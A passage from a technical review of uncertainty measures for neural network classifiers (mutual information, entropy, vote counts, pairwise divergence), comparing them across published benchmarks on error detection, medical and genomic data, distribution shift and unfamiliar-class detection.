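Mutual information is the epistemic part of the uncertainty for a system that predicts with a random pass and treats the average of the passes as the truth. Most systems predict with the average instead. If the average also stands in for the truth, the epistemic part is zero by definition, and all 0.584 bits of B's predictive entropy count as aleatoric. With a random pass as the predictor, the total is still 0.584 bits, but about half of it counts as epistemic. This supports Gillis and Trappenberg's view that the decomposition is a modelling convention.

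Schweighofer and colleagues tested the measures on four image datasets, with ten sampled models each from deep ensembles, the Laplace approximation and MC dropout, and found that no measure was best throughout. For deep ensembles, comparing the predicting network with all the others was best for finding a single network's errors, while the cross-entropy between the average prediction and each network was best for finding the average's errors. For the Laplace approximation and MC dropout, measures centred on the single ordinary network were best for finding errors, whichever model predicted. In active learning, a good score had to track mutual information closely.

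### Comparing every pass with every other

The pairwise divergence in the table's last cell is the alternative that Schweighofer and colleagues had proposed in earlier work. It drops the assumption that the average is the truth, since the average may not match any single candidate model. Any of the sampled models might be the true one, so the measure compares each pass with every other:

$$K = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_{s,c}\log_2\frac{p_{s,c}}{p_{t,c}}$$

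$K$ is never smaller than mutual information. They differ by the average divergence of the averaged prediction from each pass, which is 0.390 bits for B.

The measure needs no extra passes, but it does need every class probability. Gillis and colleagues count its nested calculations as a disadvantage, since 100 passes make 9,900 ordered pairs. Rearranging the sum avoids most of that work:

$$K = -\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar p_c\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_{t,c}\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

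A program can compute this from running totals, so the arithmetic grows in proportion to $T$ and not to its square.

Pairwise divergence is also unstable, which is a more serious problem. Mutual information cannot exceed $\log_2 C$ bits, but pairwise divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if one pass assigns zero probability to a class that has positive probability in another. If B's dissenting pass changes from (0.05, 0.95) to (0.0001, 0.9999), mutual information rises from 0.298 to 0.339 bits, while pairwise divergence more than doubles, from 0.688 to 1.50 bits. One overconfident pass can therefore dominate the score, which makes it harder to set a threshold.

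### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

If expected entropy and mutual information measure different things, they should often rank inputs differently. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this while comparing nineteen uncertainty methods on thirteen tasks. The methods included MC dropout, deep ensembles, the Laplace approximation, evidential networks and several single-pass scores. The tasks included finding wrong predictions, refusing uncertain inputs, calibration, detecting corrupted images and predicting where human labellers disagree. Most of the work used ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as a second dataset.

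Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that the formula can split. For each, Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information. A correlation of 1 means both measures rank the images in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

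Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, so networks know less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement among human labellers as a stand-in for true ambiguity. Its rank correlation with the models' epistemic estimates, which were computed with a close relative of mutual information, was at most 0.45. The unavoidable correlation is probably higher, since a handful of labellers give a noisy measure of ambiguity and noise weakens any correlation, but reducing a correlation from 0.99 to 0.45 would take a great deal of noise.

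Softmax itself probably contributes to the correlation between expected entropy and mutual information. With two classes and two passes whose score gaps (the first class's score minus the second's) are 1 and −1, expected entropy is 0.84 bits and mutual information is 0.160 bits. If both gaps increase by 4, to 5 and 3, they still differ by 2, but expected entropy falls to 0.17 bits and mutual information to 0.013 bits. Both quantities shrink as the passes become confident in the same class, so a test set with many easy images will produce a high correlation.

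Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each part on the task usually assigned to the other. Mutual information predicted human disagreement notably well, and expected entropy was almost always better than mutual information at detecting corrupted images, the reverse of what the standard reading implies. The entropy of an ordinary network was less entangled with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Their rank correlation was only 0.15. However, the distance score had the advantage of training on images corrupted as severely as the test images, and it lost its lead when the corruption became stronger.

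### Tests with deliberately noisy labels

Mutual information did better in two newer studies. Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, which adds ambiguity without changing the images. They then divided the percentage rise in mutual information by the percentage rise in expected entropy. A ratio of 0 means the added noise did not change mutual information, and a ratio of 1 means both rose by the same percentage.

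Toure and Stephens found that the ratio never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value for CIFAR-10 networks with uncertain weights in every layer. It ranged from 0.74 to 1.83 when they kept a pretrained network fixed and gave only a new final part uncertain weights. With MC dropout on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it averaged about 0.10. They infer that the high correlations in the ImageNet benchmark, which started from pretrained networks, result as much from the training as from the formula.

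However, Mucsányi and colleagues compared images within one trained model, while Toure and Stephens compared test-set averages between models trained with different amounts of noise. Mutual information could do well on the second test and still rank individual images much as expected entropy does. The ideal ratio also may not be 0, because noisy labels carry less information, so a model trained on them should be less certain of what it has learned. Wimmer and colleagues also found that mutual information hardly changed as they made their data noisier, and they considered this a flaw.

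De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) propose a different criterion in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Estimates are orthogonal if neither responds to the other kind of uncertainty. According to Toure and Stephens, De Jong and colleagues also prove that valid estimates of the two kinds must be correlated. If so, a high correlation alone does not show that the split has failed. A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave epistemic estimates that met their criteria, but its aleatoric estimates failed on orthogonality. Fine-tuned networks gave different results. The best evidence for mutual information as a separate epistemic signal therefore comes from models trained in full for the task, which is also the way of getting several passes that takes the most computation.

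### Mutual information or a vote count

The usual reason to prefer mutual information to a vote count is that it ignores ambiguity. In principle it does this better than a vote count. For example, the nearly tied passes over input C had the highest possible vote variation ratio but almost no mutual information.

The benchmark shows that this advantage can largely disappear in trained networks. None of the fourteen scores that Mucsányi and colleagues computed from the passes counted top-class votes, so the benchmark does not show that votes are better. The name "epistemic" also proved a poor guide to performance. For finding wrong predictions, mutual information was among the worst scores for deep ensembles but matched predictive entropy for a network that predicts its own noise. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend choosing the score by testing it on the task, like any other setting. For a developer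 who can see only the top class of each pass, the evidence gives no strong reason to obtain full probabilities just to compute mutual information, unless the aim is to choose examples for labelling, where the value of the next label matters.

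## Experiments on catching wrong predictions

Weiss and Tonella compared the vote variation ratio with other measures in a large set of experiments on catching wrong predictions. For ensembles, it ranked well ahead of predictive entropy and mutual information, but much of that lead came from thresholds that rejected fewer inputs. In several experiments, a single forward pass did as well as many.

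### Four image tasks and a limit on false alarms

Weiss and Tonella wanted to know which score works best in a supervisor, a software component that accepts a network's prediction when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise starts a fallback. The fallback might be to stop a self-driving car at the side of the road or, in a diagnosis system, to ask a doctor. Using ordinary validation images, they looked for thresholds at which the supervisor would reject 1%, 5% or 10% of correct predictions, which count as false alarms. They set the thresholds from correct predictions alone because the errors developers know about may not resemble the ones that occur in use.

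The four tasks were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, European traffic signs, and ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. The traffic signs are the most realistic of these, since many of the images are poor and some signs are much rarer than others. The experiments covered four kinds of model:

- ordinary networks, with three single-pass scores: the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy;
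- the same networks with dropout left on, for up to 100 passes;
- deep ensembles of up to 50 networks;
- Flipout networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight and draw new weights for each of up to 100 passes.

The ImageNet experiments used eight pre-trained networks, so they could cover only the first two kinds. Each model with repeated passes had four uncertainty scores: the vote variation ratio, the averaged variation ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information. Every test used both ordinary and artificially corrupted images.

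A stricter threshold raises accuracy on the accepted inputs but lowers coverage. Weiss and Tonella combined the two in one figure, their harmonic mean. If $a$ is the accuracy on accepted inputs and $k$ is the coverage, then

$$S_1 = \frac{2ak}{a+k}$$

They ranked all the combinations of model and score by $S_1$ in each setting and averaged the ranks.

### Average ranks

Lower ranks are better in the table below. The first two columns come from a single ranking of 15 combinations across 18 settings of digits, photographs and traffic signs. The last column comes from a ranking of seven combinations across 48 settings of ImageNet.

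| Score | Deep ensemble | MC dropout | MC dropout, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote variation ratio | 2.83 | 7.33 | 3.55 |
| Averaged variation ratio | 6.31 | 6.92 | 3.34 |
| Predictive entropy | 6.08 | 7.19 | 4.50 |
| Mutual information | 7.61 | 6.11 | 5.12 |
| Highest probability, one pass | 6.22 | 6.22 | 3.56 |

The single-pass score has the same rank in the first two columns because it belongs to the ordinary network in both.

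The vote variation ratio clearly performs best for ensembles, but with MC dropout on the three smaller tasks, mutual information ranks first and the vote variation ratio last. The differences are small, and the highest probability from a single pass performs close to the best of the four. On traffic signs alone, the single-pass score averaged 4.17, while the MC dropout scores averaged between 6.5 and 9.5.

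On ImageNet, both variation ratios perform about as well as the single-pass score, while predictive entropy and mutual information do worse. The entropy of one pass, at 4.42, also does worse than the highest probability, perhaps because with 1,000 classes entropy depends heavily on how the remaining probability is spread.

The Flipout networks came last, with average ranks between 12 and 13, and some of them never learned the traffic sign task. Weiss and Tonella had simply replaced the layers of an existing network with Flipout layers, as some tutorials suggest. They advise against doing this without careful tuning, but do not conclude that Flipout networks are generally worse.

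### How coarse thresholds helped the variation ratio

The case for the vote variation ratio looks different once coverage and accuracy are separated. On corrupted MNIST digits, the ensemble was right 74% of the time. These are the results for the thresholds with a 10% target:

| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Errors accepted per 1,000 inputs | $S_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote variation ratio | 65% | 91% | 59 | 0.76 |
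| Averaged variation ratio | 46% | 96% | 18 | 0.63 |
| Predictive entropy | 45% | 96% | 18 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information | 42% | 98% | 8 | 0.59 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 74% | 260 | 0.85 |

The vote variation ratio has the highest $S_1$ of the four scores, but it let through about seven times as many errors as mutual information. Switching from the first rule to the fourth would reject 230 more inputs per 1,000 and let through 50 fewer errors. The switch is worthwhile if an accepted error does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a rejected input, which is usually the case in a medical system.

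The last row applies the $S_1$ formula to a system with no supervisor. The result is higher than for any of the four scores because $S_1$ weights coverage and accuracy equally. Accepting every prediction would match or beat every ensemble result in Weiss and Tonella's main table, on all three tasks. They also define a version that can give accuracy more weight, but they base their ranks on the equally weighted one, which favors lenient thresholds.

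The four thresholds shared a 10% target and were meant to be equally lenient, but results on ordinary digits suggest that they were not. The ensemble classified 97% of the ordinary test digits correctly. The vote variation ratio accepted 95% of its predictions, and 98% of those were correct. It therefore rejected only about 4% of the correct predictions, whereas the other three scores rejected about 10%.

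This is probably because a vote count can take only a few values. If all 50 networks agree on about 95% of the digits, the strictest useful rule is to accept only unanimous votes, which rejects about 4% of correct predictions. Any stricter threshold would reject everything, so no useful threshold gives a false-alarm rate near 10%. Weiss and Tonella write that they chose the lowest achievable false-alarm rate above the target, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 4%. They acknowledge that coarse steps can make the target impossible to hit.

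The same thing happened with traffic signs, where the vote variation ratio rejected about 8% of correct predictions and the other scores about 17%. On CIFAR-10, the networks disagreed more often, which gave the vote count more usable steps. All four scores had false-alarm rates near 10% there, and the vote variation ratio no longer led. Its average rank across the 15 combinations was 3.0, compared with 1.83 for predictive entropy, 2.5 for the averaged variation ratio and 2.67 for mutual information. These ranks exaggerate the differences, because the four values of $S_1$ were equal to two decimal places.

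With MC dropout on the corrupted digits, mutual information was this time the most lenient score and had the highest $S_1$. It accepted 56% of inputs with 92% accuracy, while the vote variation ratio accepted 52% with 96% accuracy. The score that accepted more inputs again had the higher $S_1$.

These results don't prove that vote counts sort errors badly. At the stricter false-alarm target of 1%, the threshold on the ensemble's mutual information accepted 72% of the corrupted digits, with 86% accuracy. Switching at random between that threshold and the one in the table would give 88% accuracy at 65% coverage, and a single threshold between the two should do better. The vote variation ratio achieved 91% accuracy at 65% coverage, so the two scores could be equally good or the vote count could be slightly better, which full risk-coverage curves would settle.

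Corrupted ImageNet pictures allow a fairer comparison, because several scores accepted nearly the same share of them. Averaged over the eight networks, mutual information accepted 58% of the pictures with 67% accuracy, and the vote variation ratio accepted 57% with 71%, so mutual information was worse at finding errors here. The gap between the two highest probabilities in one pass also accepted 57%, with 72% accuracy, so the dropout votes had no advantage over a single run.

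The ensemble's higher accuracy also raises $S_1$ for every ensemble score. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble classified 86% correctly before any supervision, and the single network 82%.

### When twenty passes are enough

Weiss and Tonella repeated their evaluation with every number of dropout passes from 2 to 100 and every ensemble size from 2 to 50. With about 20 passes, accuracy on the accepted inputs was already close to its value with many more passes. They show this for the averaged variation ratio on ordinary images and report that predictive entropy and mutual information behave similarly.

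Unlike the other scores, the vote variation ratio allows thresholds only in steps of 0.05 when there are 20 votes, so reaching a chosen false-alarm rate may require many more votes. The paper therefore recommends it for ensembles with many members, and one of the other scores when only about 20 predictions are available. It reports no clear advantage in counting votes with MC dropout. Even 50 networks were apparently too few to reach a 10% false-alarm rate on MNIST, so the number of votes needed also depends on how often the networks disagree.

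Other quantities can take more passes to settle than test-set accuracy. In *Dropout Strikes Back*, Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov (2020) used MC dropout to predict a numerical quantity from ship propulsion data. The log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted mean and variance fit the true values, needed more than 100 passes to level off. They attributed the slow convergence to groups of units that carry nearly the same information, and sped up convergence by choosing dropout masks that keep dissimilar units.

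Raising the dropout rate to get more variation does not help. Weiss and Tonella trained ten networks at each rate from 0.1 to 0.9 on the three smaller tasks. Error detection on digits barely changed up to a rate of 0.7 and then worsened. On CIFAR-10 it began to decline at about 0.4. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked well on all three tasks.

### One pass against many in medicine

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested whether more elaborate methods find errors better than the highest probability from one pass. They compared nine confidence scores on six sets of images: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. They measured AUROC and the share of errors missed at a false-alarm rate of 20%. They avoided risk-coverage curves because more accurate models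 have an advantage on them.

They also trained the single-pass network with dropout, exactly as they trained the MC dropout network. In some earlier comparisons, the single-pass network was trained without dropout, so any difference could have come from the training rather than the repeated passes.

No method consistently beat the single-pass score. MC dropout used ten passes, and adding more did not notably improve it. Ensembles of three networks classified the images more accurately (68.2% versus 66.3% on kidney cells, for example), but they were not consistently better at identifying their own errors. Two other network designs gave the same result. The single-pass score was useful, with an AUROC above 75% on every dataset, but it still missed many errors at a false-alarm rate of 20%.

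Bernhardt and colleagues scored the dropout passes by averaged probability and by entropy, but did not test mutual information or vote counts. They left entropy out on the chest X-rays and retinal photographs because, for these two-class tasks, they had moved the boundary between "disease" and "no disease" away from a probability of 0.5 to control false positives. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so it would have rated predictions there as the most uncertain, instead of those at the new boundary. The same problem affects any system whose decision boundary has been moved, unless its uncertainty score is adjusted to match.

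For medical texts, the value of repeated passes varied with the task. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* tests language models fine-tuned to classify clinical notes, essays and social media posts from eight datasets. It measures how much performance improves as the system rejects up to half of the inputs, most uncertain first. A result of 0 means the uncertainty score is no better than random rejection, and 1 is the best possible result. The dropout score listed as SMP is, by its usual definition, the averaged variation ratio.

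| Task | Highest probability, one pass | Averaged variation ratio, MC dropout | Mutual information, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Diagnosis at outpatient visits | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Medical codes for a document | 0.25 | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Depression, from essays | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

MC dropout helped most in predicting deaths, where mutual information and the averaged variation ratio did equally well. On outpatient visits, the averaged variation ratio did slightly better than a single pass, while mutual information did worse. For medical codes, where one document can have many correct labels, both dropout scores were worse than random rejection.

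The mental health results are too noisy to rank the scores. On the depression essays, the standard deviations for MC dropout are almost 0.3, larger than the gaps between the scores. On the three datasets missing from the table, no score in these columns exceeded 0.08.

The advantage of MC dropout in predicting deaths is also less certain, because the single-pass result for that task may not be a reliable baseline. With two classes, the highest probability and the entropy of one pass must rank inputs identically. The results for these two measures agree on all five mental health datasets, but for deaths they are 0.38 and −0.27. These values cannot both come from the standard formulas applied to the same two probabilities.

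### Errors in segmented scans

A segmentation network classifies every point of an image, so one scan provides many thousands of predictions to check. Camarasa, Bos and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Comparison of Monte-Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Measures for Multi-class Segmentation*, used magnetic resonance scans of the carotid artery in the neck. The networks had to separate the channel that carries blood from the vessel wall and the background.

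The researchers trained 144 networks, one for each combination of eight training-set sizes, nine dropout rates and two types of dropout. The largest training set had scans from 69 patients, and the test set had scans from 52 others. After 50 passes per scan, they used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each uncertainty score found the misclassified points. This measure suits scans where most points are easy background and errors are rare.

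That experiment compared four scores, none of which was variation ratio, predictive entropy or mutual information. The first was the variance of each class's probability from pass to pass, averaged over the classes. The second, "averaged entropy", differs from predictive entropy because it measures how widely the sampled probabilities of a class are scattered. If every pass gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, averaged entropy is at its lowest and predictive entropy is at its highest. The other two scores measured how much the sampled probabilities of the two leading classes overlap. Variance and averaged entropy were better at detecting errors than the overlap scores, and Camarasa and colleagues recommended variance because it takes less computation.

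A year later, the same group added predictive entropy and mutual information in *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation* (Camarasa, Bos and colleagues, 2021). They again used 144 combinations of settings. Both new scores beat all four earlier ones, so variance was no longer the recommended score. The group also made a separate uncertainty map for each class, treating the task as that class against everything else. On these maps, entropy beat both mutual information and the variance of the class's probability.

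The large number of networks makes these rankings more reliable for carotid scans. But all the networks performed the same task on data from the same group of patients, so the rankings may not hold for other organs or for whole-image classification. Neither experiment included the variation ratio.

### Standard deviation and mutual information in genomics

The standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across the sampled predictions is a simpler score than mutual information. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) used this score throughout *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* and then checked how closely it followed the other two scores.

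Saran and colleagues used neural networks to predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA, and to predict which of four types a cell belongs to from its gene activity. They sampled predictions using MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and Bayesian neural networks with Flipout layers. Dropout and the Bayesian networks each made 100 passes. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

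They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of input pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau between standard deviation and mutual information was 0.85 to 0.98, meaning they ranked about 93% to 99% of pairs in the same order. Agreement with predictive entropy varied much more, from 0.40 to 0.95. Toure and Stephens's approximation, which calculates mutual information from the variances of the class probabilities, may explain why standard deviation and mutual information rank inputs so similarly. Using mutual information instead of standard deviation to find errors in these tasks would have changed little.

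Mutual information also responded to incorrect training labels. Saran and colleagues swapped half of the labels between two of six proteins, which lowered accuracy with MC dropout from 95% to 79%. Mutual information rose roughly 40-fold for sequences assigned to one of the two and 20-fold for the other, but at most doubled for the remaining four. The passes therefore disagreed most where the errors were, which is useful for catching mistakes but hard to reconcile with the view that mutual information ignores noise in the data.

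The rankings also show how much individual scores keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. On the real RNA data, tau between the ranking from five dropout passes and the one from all 100 was 0.78. With 50 passes it was 0.91, so between 4% and 5% of pairs were still in the opposite order. The 50-pass ranking would probably agree less well with one from 100 new passes, because its 50 passes were among the original 100.

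In a more difficult test with 27 proteins, Saran and colleagues kept only predictions with a standard deviation below 0.1. This retained 65% of them and raised average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks true binding sites above other sequences, from 0.20 to 0.22. Keeping only the most confident 10% raised it to 0.36. The filter kept 57% of the true examples for the five proteins with the least training data, compared with 68% for the five with the most.

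Standard deviation was useful for finding misclassified cells with some sources of passes but not with others. The next table shows its agreement with the other two scores and the error rate among the most uncertain 10% of cells.

| Source of passes | Tau with mutual information | Tau with predictive entropy | Errors in most uncertain tenth | Errors in all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.92 | 0.92 | 11% | 1.2% |
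| MC dropout | 0.85 | 0.40 | 6% | 1% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Reviewing the most uncertain tenth of predictions would catch about nine in ten errors with the Bayesian network, about six in ten with MC dropout, and about one in twenty with the ensemble, which is worse than reviewing a random tenth.

The ensemble failed because 93% of its most uncertain cells belonged to a single type, activated CD4+ T cells. Its ten networks gave different probabilities for cells that they all classified correctly, and the ensemble's average confidence was only 75% although it was right 99% of the time. Such differences increase both standard deviation and mutual information. They don't affect the vote variation ratio when every network predicts the same class, so that measure might have done better here, but Saran and colleagues did not test it.

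## Experiments on changed and unfamiliar data

Apart from the images that Weiss and Tonella corrupted, most of the inputs in the last section resembled the training data. Models in use are also given blurred pictures, images from new cameras and objects absent from the training set. They make more errors on such inputs, and a score that ranked errors well on familiar data may rank them badly, or may still rank them well while a given value no longer indicates the same chance of error.

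### Three kinds of change

Noise or blur can corrupt an image without changing what it shows. A classifier still classifies many corrupted images correctly, so a good uncertainty score should rise when the corruption causes an error and stay low otherwise. A score that flags every blurred image doesn't help identify which ones are misclassified. The sampled predictions may still agree on a wrong answer if the blur removes a detail that all of them rely on.

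Familiar classes can also appear in new settings, such as a tissue sample from another hospital's scanner or a bear of a breed missing from the training photographs. The model can still predict the correct class, so the uncertainty score should again be higher where errors are more likely. However, networks trained on the same pictures often share a shortcut. If the cows in those pictures always stood on grass, every network may rely on grass to recognize a cow, and all of them may misclassify a cow standing somewhere else. Shared shortcuts may be one reason the networks described earlier, which were trained on photographs and tested on sketches, disagreed far less often than they erred.

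If an input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data, every answer the model can give is wrong, so the uncertainty score should be high. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, as the example of the cat on the dog-breed website showed. The position paper *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) adds that a classifier for cats and dogs may be confident even about an airplane, if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

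*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) was an early large test that included corrupted inputs, at a time when most studies of uncertainty used only ordinary test data. Deep ensembles generally gave the best uncertainty estimates. The study does not show which of the three measures is best, because studies of this kind score the predicted probabilities, using rules that reward good ranking and calibration together. Those rules cannot be applied to mutual information, which is not a probability.

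### Fifty dropout passes on seventeen shifts

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the measures directly on all three kinds of change. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, has six training sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), wildlife pictures from automatic cameras (iWildCam), tissue samples (CAMELYON) and ImageNet pictures sorted into 13 broad categories (BREEDS). The corrupted images cover 15 types of damage at five strengths. For unseen classes, they either left some classes out of training or tested a network on images from another collection.

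They made 50 dropout passes per image and computed the averaged variation ratio, predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information, but not the vote variation ratio. They also computed the highest probability from one ordinary pass. Their main metric was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

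| Change | Highest probability, one pass | Averaged variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 273 | 282 |
| Wildlife, new camera sites | 69.5 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 71.0 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 151 | 164 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 175 | 173 | 173 | 176 |
| Wildlife, new species | 217 | 180 | 175 | 218 |

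Repeated passes improved results on the corrupted images but worsened them on tissue from a new hospital. The averaged variation ratio and predictive entropy tied on the tissue task, as they must when there are only two classes. Predictive entropy did better than mutual information on 15 of the benchmark's 17 shifts. It also did slightly better than the averaged variation ratio on 10 of the 11 shifts to unseen classes, probably because the top class's chance of being right no longer matters for such images, while the spread of probability over the other classes still carries some information.

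If mutual information measures what the model has not learned, it should have been strongest on unseen classes. The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing images of unseen classes from familiar images that the network classified correctly.

| Training data and unseen images | Highest probability, one pass | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shown house numbers | 95.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 90.4% |
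| CIFAR-100, shown house numbers | 88.4% | 87.4% | 86.5% | 88.6% |
| Wildlife, new species | 85.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| House numbers, left-out digits | 93.9% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.3% |

Expected entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, detected unseen classes better than mutual information in three of the four rows. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the measures do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. No method in the benchmark consistently beat the highest probability, whether from one pass or averaged over 50.

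### Results with a pre-trained transformer

Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a vision transformer, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to each task. The choice of network often affected the results more than the choice of measure. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on CIFAR-100 images, the entropy of one pass had an AUROC of 92.0% with the convolutional network and 97.2% with the transformer. Some of the gain may come from ImageNet, which has many of the same kinds of object, so the "unseen" classes were not entirely new to the transformer.

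Dropout was risky with this network. On tissue from familiar hospitals, the ordinary transformer and the one with dropout both had 99.6% accuracy. On tissue from a new hospital, accuracy was 83.4% without dropout and only 60.5% with it, which raised AURC (times 1,000) from 62.5 to 304 for predictive entropy and 316 for mutual information. The two networks were adapted separately, with different learning rates, so the repeated passes may not have caused the drop. Still, a developer who chose the dropout version for its uncertainty scores would have got a much worse classifier for the new hospital, and could not have foreseen this from the familiar data.

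With the CIFAR-100 transformer, the Mahalanobis distance from the training images, a single-pass score, was better than the highest probability at detecting CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 94.3% against 91.9%). It was much worse at detecting errors on new subtypes of familiar classes (57.6% against 81.8%). An unfamiliar subtype can be far from the training images and still be easy to classify, so distance predicts errors poorly in that case.

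Very confident networks also create a numerical problem. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounds probabilities close to 1 to exactly 1, so those predictions tie in confidence. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this cut the transformer's AUROC for finding errors from 94.9% to about 86%. Jaeger and colleagues avoided the problem by computing softmax in 64-bit arithmetic. In a study that uses 32-bit softmax, another score may appear better only because of rounding errors in the baseline.

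### How the evaluation metric changes the ranking

On the new wildlife species, mutual information and the highest probability from one pass had almost the same AURC, 218 and 217, but their AUROCs were 76.9% and 85.5%. This is because the two networks were tested on different sets of images. For unseen classes, the benchmark removes familiar images that the network misclassified. Unseen species then made up 45% of the remaining images for the ordinary network and 40% for the dropout network. With a smaller share of unseen species to reject, the dropout network had a lower AURC at the same quality of ranking. This also explains most of the apparent benefit of dropout on the new species, where the averaged variation ratio lowered AURC from 217 to 180 but raised AUROC by only 0.1 points.

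Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found another problem with AURC: a few confident errors can dominate it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 predictions and the most confident one is wrong. That error counts at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is a large share of the few accepted predictions. Moving it from 1st to 100th in the confidence ranking reduces its contribution to AURC by 69%, although this moves it past only a tenth of the other predictions.

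Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, instead of by the number accepted. Moving the same error to 100th place then reduces its contribution by only 10%. The area under the resulting curve (AUGRC) depends on just two quantities, the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for finding errors:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the five predictions used earlier to explain AUROC, $a$ is 3/5 and AUROC is 5/6, so AUGRC is 0.12. Raising $a$ or AUROC always improves AUGRC, but it doesn't always improve AURC. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, predictive entropy from dropout had a better AURC than a network with a trained abstention score, although that network was more accurate and ranked its errors better. The network made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

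Traub and colleagues applied AUGRC to the FD-Shifts results, which changed the top three of the 13 scores on five of the six ordinary test sets. At new wildlife camera sites, the highest probability from one pass rose from sixth place to second. It had done slightly worse than predictive entropy from dropout by AURC (69.5 to 67.1), but the two were almost equal by AUGRC (55.0 to 55.1, also times 1,000). The change helped mutual information little. It still did worse than predictive entropy on nearly all the same shifts, for example by 64.9 to 60.6 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and by 101 to 95.1 on tissue from a new hospital.

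### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

The FD-Shifts results seem to contradict a well-known argument against predictive entropy. In *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) point out that predictive entropy is high both for unfamiliar inputs and for ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind, so using it to detect the unfamiliar inputs also flags the ambiguous ones. They argue that common benchmarks hide this problem because their creators removed most of the ambiguous images.

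The effect depends on how many familiar inputs are ambiguous. AUROC averages over pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. Suppose predictive entropy ranks a pair correctly 98% of the time when the familiar input is clear, and 40% of the time when it is ambiguous. If 5% of familiar inputs are ambiguous, AUROC is 95%, and the weakness is easy to miss. If half are ambiguous, AUROC is 69%.

Kirsch and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to expose the weakness. It combines the ordinary MNIST digits with artificial ones that could plausibly be read in more than one way. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls it the main community standard for testing the two kinds of uncertainty, usually with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. A model that separates the two perfectly would give the ambiguous digits high expected entropy and almost no mutual information, and would do the reverse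 for the clothing.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, illustrate the intended behavior of these measures with five small networks and one-dimensional inputs. Predictive entropy was high where two classes overlapped and where there were no training data. Mutual information was high only where there were no training data.

They also prove that a single network can have higher entropy on an ambiguous input than on an unfamiliar one. Suppose both inputs have a predictive entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.6 bits for the unfamiliar input and 0.1 for the ambiguous one. Expected entropy is predictive entropy minus mutual information, so it is 0.4 bits for the unfamiliar input and 0.9 for the ambiguous one. Since expected entropy is an average over the networks, at least one network must have lower entropy on the unfamiliar input than on the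 ambiguous one. If that network were deployed alone and its entropy used to detect unfamiliar inputs, it would flag the ambiguous input first.

### Whether mutual information repairs the problem

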